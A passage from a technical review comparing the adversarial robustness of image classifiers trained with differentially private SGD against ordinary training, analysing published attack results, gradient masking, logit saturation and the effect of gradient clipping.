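| σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 1.03 | 41.3% | 81.3% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 0.93 | 49.7% | 82.1% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 89.3% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.63 | 65.2% | 94.7% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The CW distance that Boenisch and colleagues report is probably an average over the 1,000 images. They describe it as the change required for a 100% success rate, which taken literally would be the largest change needed for any image. But the Boundary Attack failed to fool the non-private LeNet on a fifth of the images even at radius 2, which would be surprising if every image had an adversarial example within 1.21.

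At σ = 1.3 and C = 1, the settings that Tursynbek and colleagues used, the CW distance is 12% shorter than for SGD and the Boundary Attack's success rate at radius 1 is 11 percentage points higher. Two research groups, using attacks that work in different ways, thus found that a LeNet trained with DP-SGD at these settings is easier to fool than one trained with SGD.

The effect is far larger at σ = 3 and C = 10, where the CW distance falls by 88%, to 0.15. A change of that length is equivalent to changing a single pixel by 15% of its range. But these training settings are extreme. The noise on the summed gradients has standard deviation σC = 30 in each coordinate, 23 times as much as at σ = 1.3 and C = 1, and the learning rate is the same. Without the network's clean accuracy, readers cannot judge whether it is accurate enough to be useful.

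The table also shows that ε alone does not predict vulnerability. The four networks with σ = 1.3 differ only in C, so they have the same privacy guarantee. Yet the Boundary Attack's success rate at radius 1 ranges from 38.5% to 57.2% across them.

### When private networks were harder to fool

With C = 1, the Boundary Attack at radius 2 succeeded less often on the private LeNets than on the non-private one. The custom architecture shows the same pattern more clearly:

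| Custom network training | CW distance (L2) | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 1 | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.37 | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| σ = 2, C = 1 | 1.31 | 22.6% | 72.4% |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 1.24 | 26.0% | 74.1% |

By CW distance, all three private networks here were more robust than the non-private one, the reverse of the LeNet result. PGD also fooled them less often. This advantage did not hold at high clipping norms, where some custom networks resisted PGD but not the Boundary Attack, as the next section explains.

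The Boundary Attack gives opposite answers at the two radii. Subtracting the success rate at radius 1 from the rate at radius 2 shows why. For the custom networks, the 1,000 images divide as follows:

| Change the Boundary Attack needed | SGD | σ = 1.3, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 64.1% | 49.3% |
| More than 2 | 16.8% | 29.1% |

The private network has slightly more images that are very easy to attack and many more that are hard to attack, with fewer in between. The two LeNets differ in the same way, but the increase in easy targets is larger (from 27.5% to 38.5%) and the increase in hard ones is smaller (from 20.6% to 24.3%). In an evaluation at a single radius, the private network would therefore appear less or more robust than the non-private one, depending on the radius chosen.

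### Sampling error and repeated training

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to the choice of test images. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With n = 1,000 and p = 27.5%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If two networks are tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly 2 points, so a difference below about 4 points could easily be chance.

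The rise from 27.5% to 38.5% on LeNet at radius 1 is more than five standard errors, and the fall from 83.2% to 70.9% on the custom network at radius 2 is more than six. Both are almost certainly real differences between the networks tested. The fall from 79.4% to 75.7% on LeNet at radius 2 is only about two standard errors, and the falls at σ = 2 and σ = 3 are smaller still, so the evidence that private LeNets resist the Boundary Attack better at radius 2 is weak. The evidence that the custom network at σ = 1.3 is more vulnerable at radius 1, where the difference is 2.5 points, is also weak.

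Training is also random, and testing more images would not remove this source of chance. Neither Tursynbek and colleagues nor Boenisch and colleagues report repeating their training runs with different random seeds, so their results don't show how much robustness varies from one run to the next.

The LeNet results of Boenisch and colleagues give some evidence that noisy private networks are easier to fool. All eight have a shorter CW distance than the non-private network and a higher attack success rate at radius 1. But all eight are compared with the same single SGD network, and if that network were unusually robust, it could make all of them look more vulnerable. The separate pair of LeNets that Tursynbek and colleagues trained makes this explanation less likely.

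### Networks trained to resist attacks

A model owner who expects attacks would probably use adversarial training, so it matters whether DP-SGD also reduces the robustness that this training provides. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, compared small convolutional networks trained adversarially with and without DP-SGD. In the private version, they replaced each training image with an adversarial example, computed its gradient, then clipped the gradient and added noise as usual.

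They used MNIST with ε = 1 and an adversarial training radius of 0.25, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) with ε = 1 and a radius of 0.15, and CIFAR-10 with ε = 3 and a radius of 8/255. The last column below is calculated from their accuracies.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Non-private | 99.11% | 94.59% | 95% |
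| MNIST | Private | 94.70% | 73.15% | 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Non-private | 85.72% | 76.71% | 89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Private | 72.50% | 46.99% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-private | 65.97% | 33.69% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Private | 43.08% | 24.37% | 57% |

Private networks have lower robust accuracy on all three datasets. Thakkar and colleagues attribute this to clipping and noise, which limit what the network can learn. Retained accuracy is also much lower on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is higher, so an image that the private network classifies correctly is slightly more likely to stay correctly classified under attack.

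The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because of the selection problem described earlier. Before the attack, the private network classified only 43 of every 100 test images correctly, and those were probably easy ones. Under attack, the non-private network still classified 34 of the 100 correctly. If all 34 were among the private network's 43, the non-private network would have stayed correct on at least 78% of those 43, compared with 57% for the private network. The published accuracies do not show how many of the 34 were among the 43.

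Robust accuracy may be more useful to someone deploying the network, since it counts every wrong prediction, whatever the cause. DP-SGD lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 too. Retained accuracy measures only whether DP-SGD makes correct predictions more fragile, and this experiment's results on that were inconclusive for CIFAR-10.

In *Augment then Smooth* (2023), Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues studied certified robustness instead of resistance to particular attacks. They found that standard DP-SGD does not produce networks with strong certificates under randomised smoothing. This alone doesn't show that privacy harms robustness, because even without privacy, Cohen and colleagues had to train their networks on noisy images to get good certificates.

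Wu and colleagues' DP-CERT method applies the same idea to private training. It creates several noisy or adversarial copies of each training image and averages the gradients of the original and its copies before clipping. One person's image can still change the summed gradient by at most C, so the copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT achieved up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the leading earlier method at the same privacy guarantee, so at least some of the weakness of private networks can be reduced without giving up privacy.

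### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has added little to the direct comparison between DP-SGD and SGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) still cited Tursynbek et al. and Boenisch et al. for the claim that DP-SGD can make networks vulnerable. It cited *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* for the opposite finding. A later section covers that paper's experiments with pre-trained networks.

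*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* reports the most relevant new attack results. Xu and Chen trained networks with DP-SGD at ε = 3 and C = 0.1, attacked them using PGD with a radius of 4/255 (about 0.016), and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Private network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | 97% | 95% |
| Vision transformer on MNIST | 93% | 78% |
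| Convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | 58% | 3% |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. At the same radius, it lost 15 points on MNIST while LeNet lost two, so architecture seems to matter here, as it did for Boenisch and colleagues. But Xu and Chen report no attacks on non-private networks trained on these datasets, so their results show how fragile some private networks are without showing how much of that fragility comes from privacy. Without adversarial training, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network may do just as badly as the private one that fell from 58% to 3%.

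In another experiment from the same study, Xu and Chen shrank the MNIST digits by adding background around them and scaling the image back to its original size. At the highest padding ratio, 75%, LeNet had high clean accuracy but almost no robustness, classifying 86% of images correctly without an attack and only 1% under attack. The vision transformer's accuracy fell from 91% to 20%.

The other experiment reduced the number of training images in one MNIST class and kept 3,000 in each of the others. With 3,000 images, accuracy on that class was 97% with or without the attack. With 500, the attack lowered it from 93% to 83%, and with 100, from 71% to 60%. Average accuracy over all classes could hide such a loss in a rare class. Here too, only a comparison with a non-private network could show whether DP-SGD makes the problem worse.

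Other work from 2026 examines defences against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct images resembling its training data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* argues that recent defences work because they unintentionally make networks rely on features that an attacker can easily disturb. A follow-up, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), tested how well robustness predicts leakage for defences not used to fit the prediction. The fit improved from 0.60 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, when the researchers adapted their attacks to the defences and used a more robust network to judge the reconstructions.

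Networks that leaked less tended to be less robust, which is a trade-off in the same direction. But these defences do not use DP-SGD or provide a bound like ε, and a network can resist known reconstruction attacks without satisfying differential privacy. The pattern may therefore have a different cause from the one seen with DP-SGD.

Some recent citations of the older measurements are also unreliable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites Boenisch and colleagues for an increase from 19% to 95% in the success rate of "MIA" (attacks that guess whether a record was in the training data). Those figures are success rates of the Boundary Attack, which changes test images. The 95% also comes from a custom network that Boenisch and colleagues trained as an example of gradient masking, so it is not typical of DP-SGD.

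For text classifiers and language models, comparable measurements are hard to find. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) tests whether attacks can extract information about the training data from large language models fine-tuned with differential privacy, but not whether small changes to a prompt cause errors. The image results can't be applied directly to text, because an attacker usually changes a text by replacing words or characters, and an L2 or L∞ radius measured in pixel values has no direct equivalent for those changes.

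## Why did some private networks look robust, and what broke that appearance?

Some networks trained with DP-SGD at high clipping norms looked robust because attacks that follow the gradient of the loss failed on them. Other kinds of attack fooled these networks more easily than they fooled ordinary networks. The most likely explanation is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist close to the original inputs but the network's gradients do not lead to them.

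### The plateau

Accuracy under attack normally falls towards zero as the attack radius grows. But when Tursynbek and colleagues attacked private MNIST networks with FGSM, the accuracy of networks trained with C = 3 levelled off at large radii, and networks trained with larger values of C levelled off at a higher accuracy.

Tursynbek and colleagues took this as a sign that privacy and robustness can improve together. Raising the clipping threshold C also raises the noise in DP-SGD. Earlier research on very deep networks had found that noisy gradients help training escape saddle points and local minima, and they attributed the plateau mainly to this effect.

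Boenisch and colleagues found a similar plateau with PGD on their custom network. They raised the L∞ radius from 0 to 0.5 in increments of 0.025 and ran 40 PGD steps at each radius. At σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10, the success rate levelled off below 100%. At a radius of 0.3, it stopped rising after about ten steps, so longer attacks didn't help. Their LeNet showed no plateau at any setting.

A plateau in accuracy under attack is suspicious at a large radius. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that an L∞ radius of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same solid grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so about 90% of MNIST images must have an adversarial example within this radius. An attack that succeeds much less often than that is missing adversarial examples that exist.

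Gradients of exactly zero would produce such a plateau. FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so where the gradient is zero it returns the original image at every radius. If a network classifies 30% of the test images correctly and has a gradient of exactly zero on each of them, its accuracy under FGSM cannot fall below 30%. If a higher C raises that share to 40%, the plateau rises too.

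PGD has the same problem, since extra steps don't move the image when the gradient is zero. Tiny but nonzero gradients would not stop either attack in its L∞ form, which uses only the gradient's sign. Zero gradients could explain both plateaus, but neither research group reported how many images had an input gradient of exactly zero.

### Three kinds of useless gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can make gradients useless:

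- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the network contains operations without a usable derivative or because of numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices at prediction time.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** are too small or too large to guide an attack, often because the computation passes through very many layers.

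Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

DP-SGD is not designed to stop adversarial examples, so any gradient masking it causes is accidental. It can't cause stochastic gradients, because the trained network always gives the same scores for the same input. The other two kinds of masking, shattered gradients and vanishing or exploding gradients, are possible and can overlap. For example, when a computer rounds a very small gradient to zero, the gradient has vanished and is also numerically wrong.

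### Attacks that do not need the loss gradient

Boenisch and colleagues also attacked the custom network with CW, which uses gradients of the logits, and with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. The results at higher clipping norms were:

| Custom network training | CW distance (L2) | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 1 | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
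| SGD | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 1.17 | 26.6% | 77.6% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 0.80 | 51.3% | 94.2% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.45 | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.29 | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 100.0% |

The last two rows show the networks on which PGD plateaued. At radius 1, the Boundary Attack succeeded on them about five times as often as on the non-private network. They were more vulnerable to this attack than any other network in the comparison, including the LeNets.

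The PGD and Boundary Attack figures use different norms, so they are not directly comparable. The CW distances can be compared with PGD's L∞ radius, because no single pixel can change by more than the L2 length of the whole change. At σ = 2 and C = 10, CW found adversarial examples at an L2 distance of 0.29, probably an average, while PGD failed on some images at an L∞ radius of 0.3. Any example at an L2 distance of 0.29 also lies within that radius. Some images may have needed a longer change, but a change spread over many pixels has a much smaller L∞ size than L2 length, so most of the CW examples were probably well inside the region PGD searched.

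Masking explains the robustness of the custom networks with C = 1 less convincingly, because at radius 2 even the Boundary Attack succeeded less often on them than on the non-private network. It also may not explain the robust private networks in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, which a later section covers.

### Transfer attacks

Transfer attacks are another way around useless gradients, because the attacker computes gradients on a different network. For each target, Boenisch and colleagues chose 1,000 images that it classified correctly, built adversarial examples from them on another network, and tested these on the target. They used CW in one experiment and PGD with an L∞ radius of 0.3 in another. The same patterns appeared in both:

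- Adversarial examples transferred better from non-private to private networks than from private to non-private ones.
- Examples built on private networks with C = 1 or 3 fooled other private networks more often than examples built on the non-private network did.
- Networks with high clipping norms were easy targets but poor sources. The networks with a PGD plateau seemed to be the easiest targets of all.

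The most useful of these results is that an attacker could fool the plateau networks without using their gradients, so their resistance to PGD did not mean that adversarial examples were rare.

The other patterns are harder to interpret. CW searches for the smallest change that fools the source network, so its examples lie just beyond that network's decision boundary. It took smaller changes to fool most private networks than to fool the non-private one, and smaller changes are less likely to fool another network. This could explain why CW examples transferred poorly from private to non-private networks. It can't explain the PGD results, because PGD used the same radius for every network.

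In the PGD experiment, masking itself could make a network a poor source of transferable adversarial examples, because if its gradients are zero, PGD can't turn an image into an effective adversarial example, and the result is unlikely to fool any other network. Boenisch and colleagues also noticed that PGD changed connected regions of the image on the non-private network, whereas on more private networks the changes looked more like random noise. Zero gradients could explain the noise, since PGD starts from a random point within the permitted radius and would stay there if the gradient were zero throughout. The researchers did not test this explanation.

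PGD examples transferred much better than CW examples overall, probably because their perturbations were larger. With an L∞ radius of 0.3, PGD can change a 784-pixel image by up to 8.4 in L2 norm, while the average CW changes were mostly below 1.4.

### Seven warning signs

Boenisch and colleagues compiled seven properties of networks with useful gradients from the work of Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues. A network that lacks one of them may have masked gradients. The two plateau networks compare as follows:

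1. **Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks.** Boenisch and colleagues reported no FGSM results, so this remains open.
2. **Attacks with full access to the network beat attacks without it.** The plateau networks appear to fail. The Boundary Attack needs only predicted classes and succeeded on all 1,000 images at an L2 radius of 2, while PGD had full access and never reached 100%.
3. **Gradient-based attacks beat gradient-free attacks.** The same comparison applies, since the Boundary Attack is also gradient-free.
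4. **Unbounded attacks reach 100% success.** The plateau networks pass, because CW has no fixed radius and succeeded on every image.
5. **More steps increase the success rate.** The plateau networks fail, because extra steps stopped helping after about ten.
6. **A larger radius increases the success rate.** The plateau networks fail, because the success rate levelled off as the radius grew.
7. **Direct attacks beat transfer attacks.** The plateau networks were easy targets for transfer attacks. This is consistent with masking but doesn't show that transfer worked better than attacking them directly.

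The fifth sign, the plateau in PGD's success rate as steps are added, is weak on its own because PGD would also level off on a robust network. Carlini and colleagues even advise testers to add steps until the success rate stops rising, since that suggests the attack has reached its limit. The plateau is suspicious here because other attacks succeeded.

The list leaves out one sign that Athalye and colleagues include: random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the radius. This check doesn't use gradients and would take little compute on an MNIST network.

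*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) shows that passing some of these tests does not rule out gradient masking. One of its CIFAR-10 networks was trained with clipped gradients but without differential privacy. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 54% under FGSM, 11.5% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. An ordinary ResNet-18 image classifier scored 43%, 0% and 0%.

The clipped network therefore looked more robust under the weaker attacks, although AutoAttack fooled both networks on every image. The large gap between FGSM and AutoAttack revealed the masking. The third test would not have revealed it, because SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, was weaker than PGD and left the clipped network with 41% accuracy.

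Gomes also proposes measuring the angle between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to the same image. If the gradient at the original image is a good guide, the two changes should point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.12 for the clipped network and 0.72 for one trained on PGD examples with a radius of 8/255. But the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0.06, so a low value suggests masking only if the network also appears robust.

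### When CW also overestimated robustness

Boenisch and colleagues then looked for training settings that would cause masking while keeping the network fairly accurate. They presented three examples, m1, m2 and m3, all using the custom architecture. PGD reached a plateau on all three.

| Network | Training | CW distance (L2) | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 1 | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 2 |
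|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | SGD, 50 epochs | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| m1 | σ = 2, C = 5, 50 epochs | 1.34 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| m2 | σ = 2, C = 6, 40 epochs | 1.64 | 80.7% | 95.2% |
| m3 | σ = 2, C = 7, 20 epochs | 1.82 | 82.7% | 99.8% |

By CW distance, all three private networks look more robust than the non-private one. The Boundary Attack gives the opposite result, where a change of length 1 was enough to fool them on at least 80% of images. This result is more reliable because each adversarial example proves that a small change can fool the network, and CW had failed to find those changes.

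The Boundary Attack results even limit how large the true average distance can be. For m3, 82.7% of images have an adversarial example within 1 and another 17.1% have one within 2. The remaining 0.2% cannot need more than 28, the greatest possible distance between two MNIST images. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example is therefore at most

$$0.827\times 1+0.171\times 2+0.002\times 28\approx 1.23,$$

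well below the 1.82 that CW reported, if the two sets of test images were similar. The same calculation gives at most about 1.13 for m1, compared with 1.34 from CW.

A few poor adversarial examples may have raised the average L2 change for CW. Several of those for m3 were completely black. Erasing a digit drawn with 81 white pixels takes an L2 change of 9, so even a small share of such images would raise the average noticeably. CW still counts as having succeeded on them, which is why 100% success in an unbounded attack is weak evidence of its quality. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the changes instead, but this can also mislead if the attack is weak, as m3 shows.

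These three networks were chosen to demonstrate masking, so they don't show how often it happens. Their clipping norms and training lengths both differ, which makes it impossible to separate the two effects. A higher clipping norm does not always make CW less effective, since CW still found adversarial examples at a distance of 0.29 with σ = 2 and C = 10.

### How the gradients could become useless

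Boenisch and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring gradients inside their networks on a batch of test images. At the first fully connected layer, gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 in the non-private networks and from about −200 to 200 in private custom networks. The range grew with the clipping norm, C. Private networks also had a larger share of gradients that were exactly zero, and in the custom architecture this share rose with C. In m1, m2 and m3, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large.

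Very large logits could explain both observations. A function called softmax turns the logits into class probabilities. For an image x of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class i and $p_i$ is its probability. If the correct logit is far above all the others, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0. Every term in the gradient then has a factor close to zero.

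If a two-class network gives an image's correct class a logit 6 higher than the wrong class, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.0025, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all logits by 20 leaves every prediction the same, but it widens the gap to 120 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻⁵². Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient disappears.

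If the correct logit is instead behind by 6, the wrong class already has a probability close to 1, so multiplying the logits by 20 makes the gradient about 20 times larger. The same change of scale produces zero gradients for confident, correct predictions and very large gradients for errors. A factor of 20 would also turn a logit range of ±10 into ±200.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) defines the margin as the correct logit minus the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_i}$ over the wrong classes. In standard 32-bit software, the first of two stages of rounding occurs once the margin exceeds about 16.6, when $p_y$, the probability of the correct class, rounds to exactly 1. The first term of the gradient then vanishes, so the gradient still directs the attack to raise the wrong logits but no longer to lower the correct one.

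The other terms stay nonzero at much larger logit gaps. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, or $e^{-87}$. Some systems round anything smaller to zero, while others keep less precise numbers down to about $e^{-104}$. A wrong class therefore drops out of the gradient once its logit trails the correct one by about 87 to 104, depending on the system. If every wrong class is that far behind, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

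Attacks on the logits avoid this problem because the gap between two logits has a slope of ordinary size even when the gap is 120. The Boundary Attack also avoids it because it uses only which logit is largest.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) also identifies rounding and underflow, where a number becomes too small to store, as reasons cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. Yu proposes a loss that rescales the logits to reduce these errors, and reports that it produces stronger attacks than the cross-entropy, CW and DLR losses on MNIST and two sets of colour photographs.

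Saturated probabilities remain a hypothesized cause of zero gradients in private networks, because Boenisch and colleagues did not report the logits. Inactive ReLUs are another possible cause. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged. When it outputs zero, its derivative is also zero, so no gradient passes through it.

Inactive ReLUs alone are unlikely to explain the whole plateau. If every unit in a layer is inactive for an image, the gradient is zero, but the later layers receive only zeros and predict the same class for every such image. The network could then classify only one digit's images correctly with a zero gradient. If some units remain active, they usually pass on a gradient that PGD can use. Inactive units could make that gradient less informative, and the custom network has only 32 units in its hidden fully connected layer, compared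 with 120 in the first such layer of the LeNet.

Dividing all the logits of a plateau network by 20 or 100, which changes no predictions, and running PGD again could separate the two explanations. If the success rate rises sharply, saturated probabilities were the cause, as in the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein repaired this way. If the rate stays the same, the cause lies deeper in the network.

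Neither explanation fully accounts for CW's failure on m1, m2 and m3. CW uses logits, so saturated probabilities should not affect it. But it has to balance the size of the change to the input against the logit gap, and either very steep slopes or an extreme scale could make that harder. When Croce and Hein tested CW's logit-gap loss inside PGD-type attacks on 43 networks, it was up to 21% worse than their scale-independent DLR loss and never more than 5% better.

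### Exploding activations

*Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues, 2020) provides independent evidence that DP-SGD can inflate a network's activations, the outputs of its layers. In an MNIST network with ReLUs, the L2 length of the first layer's activations during training was about three times as large under DP-SGD as under SGD. The network had almost the same architecture as the custom network of Boenisch and colleagues.

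Modest growth in each layer would be enough to produce very large logits. The custom network has four layers with weights, so if each one roughly doubled the scale of its output, the logits would grow by a factor of about 16. Papernot and colleagues measured only the first layer, so the growth in the later ones is unknown. A later section discusses how noise might enlarge the weights.

Large activations also make private training less accurate. They lead to longer gradients, so clipping removes more of the information in them. Papernot and colleagues therefore replaced ReLUs with bounded functions of the form

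$$\phi(x)=\frac{s}{1+e^{-Tx}}-o ,$$

where s sets the range of outputs, T the steepness and o the offset. With s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1, this is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Using tanh brought the activations back to about the size seen in the non-private ReLU network. At the same privacy guarantee, accuracy rose from 96.6% to 98.1% on MNIST and from 61.6% to 66.2% on CIFAR-10.

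Papernot and colleagues did not test whether tanh makes private networks more robust, and Boenisch and colleagues suggested doing so in future work. Any such test would need gradient-free attacks, because tanh can also mask gradients. Its curve is nearly flat for large inputs, and in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, so its computed derivative there is zero.

### Would current tests catch the problem?

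AutoAttack would probably show that the plateau networks are less robust than they looked. Its cross-entropy attack could fail just as PGD did, but large logits should not stop its DLR attack or its Square Attack, and only one of the attacks has to succeed. The study *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and uses it at several radii on 1,024 images per network, though the networks were not trained with DP-SGD.

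Croce and Hein stress that their AutoAttack is a minimum standard. Carlini and colleagues also call for adaptive attacks, which testers tailor to each network. For a private network with very large logits, a tester could divide the logits by a constant or run the attack in 64-bit arithmetic, where probabilities round to zero only once the gap between logits reaches about 708 to 745. The loss function that Barron and colleagues propose would help less, because it restores the gradient of the correct logit only up to a gap of about 88.

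Lower precision would make the problem worse. Barron and colleagues find that in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, $p_y$ rounds to 1 at a margin of only about 5.5. The terms for the wrong classes remain nonzero at much larger margins, so PGD would still have a gradient to follow, but a less accurate one.

Carlini and colleagues also warn against relying on FGSM alone, but it was the only attack behind the plateau reported by Tursynbek and colleagues. Their August 2021 revision still attributes the plateau to gradient noise, and it neither mentions gradient masking nor cites Boenisch and colleagues. Its PGD results don't test the plateau because they are for C = 1, where no plateau appeared.

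The plateau that Tursynbek and colleagues observed probably has the same cause as the one on the custom network, but the evidence is indirect. Their version of LeNet has larger filters and wider fully connected layers than the LeNet on which Boenisch and colleagues saw no plateau. FGSM can also fail when gradients are not zero, if the loss rises close to the image and then falls before the end of the single large step. Running a Boundary Attack on Tursynbek and colleagues' networks at C = 3 and above would show whether they were robust, and running PGD with rescaled logits would help explain why FGSM failed.

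## What does gradient clipping do to robustness?

Gradient clipping has no consistent effect on robustness in the experiments that vary it separately from noise. It made one small network easier to fool and another mostly harder to fool. A mathematical model shows how clipping could improve robustness, but it leaves out most of what happens in neural network training. There is better evidence that private training reduces accuracy most on rare and difficult examples, and clipping is probably part of the reason.

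Clipping is hard to study on its own because changing the clipping norm C also changes the noise, which has standard deviation σC in DP-SGD. Researchers have separated the two by holding the noise fixed while varying C, or by setting σ to zero. A network trained with σ = 0 has no privacy guarantee and is useful only as a comparison.

### Changing the clipping norm with fixed noise

Tursynbek and colleagues varied C on MNIST while keeping the standard deviation of the noise at σ instead of σC. Networks trained with a smaller C were less robust to FGSM. When the noise grew with C, as it normally does, a larger C made the networks less robust. Both results make sense if a larger C improves robustness by preserving more of each gradient, but the extra noise reduces robustness by more.

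However, holding the noise fixed doesn't fully isolate the effect of clipping. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 and C falls from 1 to 0.5. The clipped gradients become shorter but the noise stays the same, so more of each update is noise. The noise multiplier, which is the standard deviation divided by C, rises from 1.3 to 2.6, so the network with the smaller C is also more private. The loss of robustness could come from clipping, from the weaker signal, or from both.

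FGSM can also give misleading results, as it did for the network that Gomes trained with clipped gradients. If gradient masking was stronger at some values of C than at others, FGSM could put the networks in the wrong order.

### Clipping without noise

Boenisch and colleagues included networks with σ = 0 in their MNIST experiments, with these results:

| Network | Training | CW distance (L2) | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 1 | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 2 |
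|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | SGD | 1.21 | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| LeNet | Clipping only, C = 1 | 1.11 | 38.0% | 71.3% |
| LeNet | Clipping only, C = 10 | 1.12 | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Custom | SGD | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Custom | Clipping only, C = 1 | 1.41 | 19.5% | 65.2% |
| Custom | Clipping only, C = 10 | 1.38 | 17.0% | 71.7% |

Clipping made LeNet about 8% less robust and the custom network 15% to 18% more robust, as measured by CW distance. On LeNet with C = 1, the Boundary Attack succeeded more often at radius 1 and less often at radius 2, so clipping increased the number of both very easy and hard targets. On the custom network, the attack's success rate barely changed at radius 1, but at radius 2 it fell by 18 percentage points with C = 1 and by 11.5 points with C = 10.

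With 1,000 test images per network, the changes on LeNet at radius 1 and on the custom network at radius 2 are at least five standard errors, too large to be due to the choice of images. The changes on the custom network at radius 1 could easily be due to chance.

These results also help explain the vulnerability of the private networks in earlier sections. On LeNet with C = 1, adding noise at σ = 1.3 raised the success rate at radius 1 only from 38.0% to 38.5%, so nearly all of the increase over SGD came from clipping alone. With C = 10, noise had a much larger effect, raising the success rate at radius 1 on the custom network from 17.0% to 86.9%. Clipping therefore can't explain why the private networks with high clipping norms were so fragile.

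The two clipping norms gave similar results, even though a norm of 10 should clip far fewer gradients than a norm of 1 and so keep the networks closer to those trained with SGD. The LeNet with C = 10 was even easier to fool at radius 1 than the one with C = 1. Many gradients may have been longer than 10. If not, some of the difference from SGD may be ordinary variation between training runs. Boenisch and colleagues report neither gradient lengths nor repeated runs, so neither explanation can be checked.

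Clipping also makes each training step smaller. All these networks used a learning rate of 0.05, so the weights changed less over 50 epochs in a network whose gradients were often clipped than in one trained with SGD. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate for each network, or at least include an SGD network with a lower learning rate.

### How clipping could improve robustness

Bu and Zhang offer a theoretical argument in favour of clipping in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*. They study a simple problem with two equally common classes. Each input has d coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution:

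- In the negative class, every coordinate has mean −θ and standard deviation s.
- In the positive class, every coordinate has mean θ and standard deviation Ks, where K > 1.

(Bu and Zhang write σ for s.) The positive class is harder to classify because its inputs are more spread out.

The classifier adds an intercept b to the sum of the coordinates and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Every coordinate has a fixed weight of 1, and training adjusts only b. The two classes are symmetric across coordinates, so equal weights are best both with and without an attack. Raising b moves the decision boundary towards the negative class.

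An attacker with an L∞ radius of γ does the most damage by moving every coordinate by γ towards the other class. This changes the sum by dγ, so the share of inputs misclassified under attack is

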